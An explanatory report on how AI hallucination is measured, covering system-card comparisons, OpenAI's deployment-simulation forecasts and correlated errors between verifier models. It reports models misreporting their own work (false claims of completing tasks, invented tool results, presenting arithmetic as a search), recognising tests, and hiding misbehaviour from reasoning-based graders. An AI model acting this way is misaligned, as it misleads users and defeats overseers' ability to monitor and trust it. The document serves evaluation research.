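The tests have changed too much for these results to show how far hallucination has fallen since GPT-5.

| Model tested | Prompts | Compared with | Errors counted in responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | Representative | o3 | Major | 78% fewer responses with an error |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Representative | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Major | Level or slightly better |
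| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | GPT-5.4 | Any | 3% fewer responses with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Three hard sets | GPT-5.3 Instant | Any | Significantly better |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Flagged by users | GPT-5.5 | Any | Slightly fewer errors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Three hard sets | GPT-5.5 Instant | Any | About 60% lower error rates |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | GPT-5.6 Sol | Any | Substantially fewer errors |

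The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol are not directly comparable. In July, OpenAI found that Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. The August card reports a 60% reduction, but it covers a different version of Sol and compares it with GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model. The larger reduction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Sol improved much in between.

The response-level error rates in the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 cards are based on different prompts and different criteria for which errors count. A response with one minor mistake fails only under the GPT-5.5 card's criteria. A higher rate for GPT-5.5 would therefore not show that the model was worse.

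The same model can have different figures in two cards. OpenAI says its comparison values come from the latest versions of older models and may differ from the values it published at launch. In the August card, OpenAI also warns against comparing safety scores across cards because graders, datasets and policies change. That warning is in the section on disallowed content, but the same reasoning applies to factual errors.

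Hallucination rates are comparable only between models in the same system card, tested on the same prompts and scored by the same grader. Reasoning effort and browsing should also match, unless the goal is to compare products as users receive them.

### Missing inputs, false premises and other languages

These tests all check whether a model's claims about the world are true. A model can also make false claims about its own situation, such as by describing a photograph that the user forgot to attach. OpenAI reports tests for this under deception, but an invented description is a hallucination regardless of why the model produced it.

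The GPT-5 system card has three relevant tests. In the first, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. In the second, the browsing tool did not work, and the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. The third used AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that are unanswerable, underspecified or based on a false premise. gpt-5-thinking recognised only 53% of the cases in which it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3.

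OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with disabled tools and missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them, so part of the improvement may be specific to such situations. GPT-5.2's results give some reason to worry about this. When images were missing, it tried to answer 54% of the time when the output requirements were lenient and 89% of the time when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer. GPT-5.1's rate was about 34% in both cases.

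OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 followed the formatting instruction instead of abstaining. Many business products require this kind of format because other software has to read the output. A developer can reduce the risk by allowing "not available" as a value, then testing the product with some of the inputs removed.

With a broken browsing tool, GPT-5.2 (9.1%) did about as well as GPT-5.1 (9.4%). On a newer version of this test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to admit that search was unavailable. This improvement may not have continued, since the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the overview point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

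Anthropic's recent cards report similar tests, including false premises, missing context or tools, and questions in several languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for the older Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, which are about the material the model was given. The card also reports tests of whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure, but the comparison covers only Claude models, so it doesn't show how Mythos Preview would do against GPT or Gemini.

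Resistance to pressure needs its own test because a model can give the right answer and then abandon it when the user pushes back. For example, a model may correctly warn twice that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, then agree that it is safe the third time the user insists. A test that grades only the first response would miss this error.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card reports accuracy on professionally translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. GPT-5.2 answered 91.3% of questions correctly in Spanish and 80.8% in Yoruba, so its error rate in Yoruba was more than twice as high. This gap makes it unsafe to assume that a hallucination rate measured mostly in English holds for Yoruba speakers, although choosing a wrong option is different from volunteering a false claim.

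Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark tests both closed-book and grounded answers, but its prompts were written or selected for the test, not sampled from Gemini users' questions, so its scores can't be compared with OpenAI's rates on ChatGPT conversations. To compare the three companies' models, a buyer would need to run them all on the same prompts with the same grader.

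## Forecasting fabrication rates by replaying past conversations

A developer who tests a model on ordinary ChatGPT prompts is in effect forecasting how often users will see errors, and can check that forecast only by measuring again after release. OpenAI does both in a method called deployment simulation. It replays past conversations, has an unreleased model write the next response, and counts how often that response shows some unwanted behaviour. After release, it repeats the count on the released model's real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report how well this worked for the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

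### The five steps

1. OpenAI samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking.
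4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a grader prompt for each category. The share of replayed responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast was.

Each replay produces only one response, so the new model always continues a conversation that the older model helped to write. It can repeat the older model's mistakes but can't build on its own. Models building on their own mistakes may be one reason hallucination rates rose in HalluHard's later turns. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

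### Scale and hypotheses

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 are with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses in 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine cover other behaviour, such as misreporting what a tool returned.

All the conversations come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes business accounts, products that other developers build on the models, and any conversation with a file attachment. Questions about an uploaded file, such as a contract, are grounded tasks, and leaving them out means the forecasts provide little evidence about how often a model misreports a user's files.

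The team registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming the previous model's rates.
- They would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of responses.

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the replays more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the revised forecasts. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative.

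### Overall accuracy

When the real rate of a behaviour changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time, against 54% for the challenging prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the 92% among its key points but omits the 1.5-fold condition. The simulation was right in 12 of 13 comparisons and the challenging prompts in 7, all about disallowed content, the only area the challenging prompts cover. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on them, so they could not predict a change. In the other ten comparisons, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

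Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of a category and a model. Any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

The registered test of the first hypothesis is more demanding. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real responses, the forecast's score is

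$$-\frac{K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}.$$

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count more probable. The simulation scored lower in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the old rates (p = 0.66). Overall, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

The simulation predicted the new rates more closely than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 that did not. Its advantage in the first group is less useful than it looks, because a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. Assuming no change is also bound to do badly in categories picked because they changed.

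On the second hypothesis, the simulation beat the challenging prompts on average (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues do not treat the result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted.

### The categories closest to hallucination

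Seven of the 20 categories involve some kind of false or misleading statement. The rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| False claims to have completed the task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
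| Claims of first-hand physical experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| False claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator use presented as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate for tool results tripled from GPT-5.2's level, as forecast, and ended within 5% of the predicted value.

The forecast rate of fabricated facts was less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was 20% higher than GPT-5.2's. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, far more than sampling error could explain with this many conversations. The forecast rate of concealed uncertainty was 39% above GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was almost the same as GPT-5.2's.

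The simulation also had a worse average score than the old rates only because of the fabricated-facts category. The team had at first registered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the old rate look like a poor predictor. The simulation was ahead on average before this error was corrected, though not significantly, and fell behind afterward.

The fabricated-facts category is much narrower than its name suggests. The grader flags a response only if the model presents information as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it isn't. A made-up page number stated as fact counts if the model wrote in its reasoning that the number was made up, but not if the model simply recalled the wrong number. Mistakes of the second kind are probably far more common. OpenAI's factual-error test on ordinary prompts found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses, over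 twenty times its rate of fabricated facts. A forecast of 127 per 100,000 therefore doesn't measure how often users will read something false.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that the method could forecast any property of a deployed model, so it isn't limited to cases where a model knowingly fabricates. A grader that checks claims against the web would let it forecast ordinary hallucination. OpenAI has already used such a grader on representative prompts before release, so it would only need to publish the forecast and run the same grader again after release.

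### Imperfect replays and changing traffic

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because users of the new model have different conversations. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}}=\frac{\text{replay of GPT-5.2's conversations}}{\text{replay of GPT-5.4's conversations}}\times\frac{\text{replay of GPT-5.4's conversations}}{\text{actual rate}}$$

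GPT-5.4 writes all the responses. The first ratio measures the change in conversations, and the second measures the lack of realism. The two can cancel out, so a forecast may be accurate despite two large errors.

According to OpenAI, the median error across all the forecasts was 1.5-fold, but the largest errors were roughly ten times that. Most of the biggest errors came from the replay. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. With a perfectly realistic replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay generated responses with a different pipeline from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

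Traffic can change while the same model is in use. In the typical category, the flagged rate varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions, but it still suggests replaying the latest conversations available rather than drawing on a longer period, as the study did.

Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release can't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produces both figures. If it misses half of all fabrications each time, the two figures can match and both be half the true rate.

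### Simulated tools

Tool calls are hard to replay because their results depend on the outside world. A web search from March may return different pages in June, and a file may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

OpenAI has a second language model simulate the tools by writing what each one would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. Another model was then shown a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and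 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

This shows only that one judge was fooled in coding sessions. For hallucination, a more relevant test would replay questions that need a web search. If the simulator invents a plausible page and the new model quotes it accurately, a grader that checks the live web will mark the quote as a false claim, even though the model would not have made it in real use.

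### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a pilot of the method. OpenAI used the estimates mainly to look for worrying increases, and said it would have investigated if the most safety-relevant categories had worsened more.

The GPT-5.5 card forecast a rise in fabricated facts. OpenAI suspected false alarms, because the software that strips personal details from conversations may mislead the grader in this category, to an extent that may vary by model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI had changed its replay software too much to fairly carry out the fifth step for GPT-5.5, which was to check the forecasts against real use.

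For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both models and compared the two replays, instead of comparing a replay with real use. This cancels any distortion that affects both models equally. Williams and colleagues had calculated their direction results similarly. The card forecasts 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task. It plays down an increase in fabricated facts, on the grounds that the rate is very low and its grader is less precise.

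These forecasts are weaker evidence than they appear. OpenAI called a change significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing several categories. With nine independent categories and no real changes, there would be a 61% chance of at least one "significant" result. The rates from replays of GPT-5.5 also differed from its real rates by a median factor of 1.5, so a 10% change is small compared with the method's known errors and is believable only if those errors affect both models almost equally.

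The GPT-6 Astra card reports that, in replays of employees' coding tasks, OpenAI found fewer signs of concealed uncertainty in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about its misbehaviour. A grader that relies on this reasoning would flag fewer responses whether Astra concealed its uncertainty less often or just wrote less about it.

### Whether models recognise the test

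A model may behave better when it detects a test, which would make the measured fabrication rate too low. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests. Most of the conventional tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. SimpleQA questions would probably be just as easy to recognize. The study didn't measure whether recognizing a test changes a model's factual accuracy.

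GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in both the real and the replayed conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and the change of style could be a clue that the conversation is a test. Unexpected events also make models more likely to treat a conversation as a test. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* mentions tool errors and files that have changed since the model last read them, both of which occur in real use.

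Newer models recognise replays more often. In the coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real session from a pair. It chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

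*GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, objects that this shows what Sol can detect rather than what Astra can. It proposes a fairer test, which is to replay Sol's sessions with Sol and use Astra as the judge. The review also argues that 9.6% is probably too low, because Astra is better at keeping things out of its written reasoning. OpenAI set aside the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This rules out written suspicion of being tested as the explanation for the improvement, but unwritten suspicion could still explain it.

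### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat is a dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they replayed recent private conversations. Using the WildChat replays, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

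Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates estimated from WildChat and the real rates, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger in six categories that they link to tool use, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and misstated tool results. WildChat is therefore least reliable in the categories closest to hallucination. Its conversations are old and mostly short, and about two-thirds of the sample have at most two user messages.

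Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Public conversations, unlike private ones, allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behavior. Switching the grader to o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models. However, both graders come from OpenAI, so they could share a bias toward OpenAI's style. Comparing hallucination rates would require repeating the exercise with a grader that checks facts.

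### Rare failures and new uses

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million responses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. A service that generated a hundred million responses a day would produce that failure about ten times daily, which could do serious harm if the failure were an invented drug dose.

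Sampling risky conversations more heavily would help. A tester could replay questions about medicine doses at twenty times their normal frequency, then give each one a twentieth of the weight in the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. It requires knowing which conversations are risky, so it would help less with failures that nobody expects.

Old conversations also can't contain requests that people make only once a new model can handle them. If an update lets ChatGPT read a whole company's accounts, nobody will have asked the previous model to do so, and a replay can't test it. The evidence for the method comes from successive models in one series, used in much the same way, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For a new use, a developer still needs to write test questions by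 hand.

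## How often two models accept the same false claim

A test before release estimates how often a model makes errors, but a lawyer or doctor can't use it to determine whether a particular answer contains one. They could ask a second model to check the answer, which is called cross-model verification. The usual argument for this is that models from different companies have different training data and methods, so they should make different mistakes and rarely accept the same false claim.

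That argument assumes that the two models' errors are roughly independent. If both tend to accept the same false claims, the second model will often approve the first one's mistakes, and nothing will warn the user. Most research on this false agreement uses the simplest setting, in which two models separately answer the same questions or judge the same claims.

### Calculating the false-agreement rate

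The false-agreement rate, FA, is the share of false claims that both models accept. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that FA depends only on $p_1$ and $p_2$, the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and on the error correlation, $\rho$. In the first section's terms, a model that accepts 10% of false claims has a sensitivity of 90%.

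For a randomly chosen false claim, let $E_1$ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second model. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so its average is FA. The covariance of $E_1$ and $E_2$ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or $FA-p_1p_2$. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which are $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Rearranging gives

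$$FA=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. FA can't exceed the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$, because the two models can't both accept more false claims than either one accepts. It reaches that limit when the less accurate model accepts every false claim that the more accurate one accepts.

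Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. The standard deviations of their accept-or-reject decisions on false claims are 0.30 and about 0.218. The probability that both accept the same false claim, FA, is therefore about $0.005+0.065\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their decisions.

| Error correlation | False claims both accept | Share of the first model's errors that the second also accepts |
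|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 50% |

The last column matters most to someone using the second model as a verifier. A verifier that catches 95% of false claims in a general test may catch only 75% of a particular model's errors.

The number of false claims that reach the user also depends on how many there were to begin with. If 200 out of 10,000 claims are false, an FA of 2.5% lets five through.

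### Independently written programs that failed together

Software engineers relied on the same assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The Airbus A310's flap controls used a two-program variant that disconnected the system if the programs disagreed.

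Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 127 that would be expected if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

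In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. For example, more than one programmer considered only one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that it is useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to attacks from some proponents of N-version programming.

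Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models in five coding tools, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs then failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

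Using a different company's tool helped surprisingly little. Among pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 out of 158 failed on exactly the same tests. Many of these programs failed about 420 tests each, a rate at which independent failures would almost never coincide. Although the programs were very accurate, false agreement in those 87 pairs was at its upper limit.

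A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, mostly because other programs outvoted one that failed more than 10,000 tests.

### Shared wrong answers in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's (349 models) and Stanford's HELM (71 models). For each pair of models, the paper counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

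Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. In a more recent legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

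Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how accuracy and a shared developer affect how often two models agree on their errors. On HELM, a shared developer added about 2 percentage points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 points, while a shared developer added 7 and a shared base architecture another 8. Many of the models there are modified versions of the same few originals, which may explain why sharing a developer or architecture matters more.

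These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not false-agreement rates. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates how often both models are wrong when at least one is from how often they then give the same wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues cite figures from Kim and colleagues showing that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2% of all questions on HELM and 17.7% on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The Hugging Face figure is higher because models made many more errors there, although they agreed on those errors less often.

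Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure, CAPA, that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree simply because both are right. CAPA subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance (64% from shared correct answers and 1.3% from shared wrong ones). If they agree 80% of the time, CAPA is about 0.42. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it also counts cases where two models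 lean towards the same wrong answer without choosing it.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. If the trend continues, each new generation of models will make fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of them.

Nine judge models that marked free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key also gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama 51%.

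### The limits of multiple-choice evidence

Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often two models would write the same false sentence, because they offer both models the same few wrong answers. If two models were asked without answer choices what year a treaty was signed, they could give different wrong years, and the disagreement would alert the user to an error.

Answer options can also hide shared ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the answer may guess it correctly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) removed the options from a set of science questions, and the number of questions that all the models failed increased. The next section discusses this result.

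Faulty answer keys can also inflate the count of shared errors. Suppose 2% of a test's keys are wrong and two models each answer 95% of the questions correctly, with independent errors. Both will answer about 1.8% of the questions correctly but be marked wrong, while both will actually be wrong on only 0.25%. Most of their apparent shared errors would come from the faulty keys. The effect is strongest for accurate models, so it could account for part of the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found.

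Some models also favour particular answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. But the pattern depended on a single very small model, so it is unlikely to explain much of the overlap between larger models.

Models' errors also overlap on questions that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Across 105 pairs of models, the correlation between the two models' average errors on each question was about 0.65, using measures that limit the influence of extreme values. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Removing questions with suspect answer keys changed the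 shared error by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main cause.

These tests have models answer questions, but a verifier usually has to accept or reject a finished claim, which may be easier or harder than producing the answer.

### Judging claims and their opposites

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement directly by having 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. The models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews.

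The researchers used two measures of whether a model accepted a claim. The first was its text answer, measured as the probability of "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second was a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict whether a claim is true from the model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading. With text answers, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims, partly because many models were too likely to answer "Yes". For a fair comparison, the researchers adjusted the cutoff for text answers so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did.

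| | Text answers, adjusted | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The probes' errors were about as correlated (0.28) as those of the text answers (0.25). When the more accurate probe was wrong, a second probe disagreed with it only about 40% of the time.

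Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without those labels. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement.

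Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. They also both accept the true claim in six of those ten. The false-agreement rate is 10%, and the lower bound is 6%. The bound misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those look exactly like two correct verdicts.

With the adjusted text answers, the bound captured 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, but with probes it captured as little as 5%. A model trained to give consistent answers to a claim and its opposite will rarely contradict itself, so a bound near zero is not evidence that two models rarely share errors.

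It is also easy to write claims that seem to be opposites but can both be true, such as "The clinic opens on Mondays" and "The clinic opens on Tuesdays." Two models that correctly accept both would appear to share an error.

On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their adjusted text answers were false. Half of the claims in these pairs were false by design, far more than in most model output. If only 2% of the claims were false and the models accepted true and false claims at the same rates, the 37% would fall to about 1%.

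The probes' confidence can help a reviewer find false claims that both probes accepted. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the accepted claims by how close the less confident probe was to rejecting them. Among the 10% closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. The ranking requires access to the models' activations, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide.

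The models gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, so the percentages don't predict how often two current models with reasoning and search would accept the same false claim. The claims also came from fixed datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

### Different families or more accurate models?

People often recommend choosing a verifier from a different model family (a group of related models, such as Llama or Qwen). In several studies, models from different families had less correlated errors than models from the same family. One of these studies, *FORUM* (2026), tested models on finding an object in an image from a phrase describing it.

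| Study and test | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *FORUM*, objects in images | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Tasks and error measures differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The Fermi study found no clear difference between families. Studies also define a family differently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) counts the original and further-trained versions of a model as separate families, although they share most of their training.

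The correlation across families is well above zero in every row. Models from different companies may learn the same misconceptions from similar text, or some claims may be hard for everyone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the second explanation with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles checking a claim against a source. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement among human annotators, and the correlation fell to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the overlap, though some items may be easy for people and hard for models.

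In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the lower correlation across families barely reduced false agreement. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with the first type of probe, and 8.4% within and 8.9% across with the second. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the share that both accept (the false-agreement rate) is $0.04+0.16\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Improving both models so that they accept 17% of false claims reduces it by about as much, with the correlation still at 0.36. Choosing a second model from a different family to get the lower correlation has no benefit if that model accepts 26% of false claims instead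 of 20%. On the dataset of simple facts, the pair with the least correlated errors had a higher false-agreement rate than the best pair (4.9% versus 0.6%) because its models were weaker.

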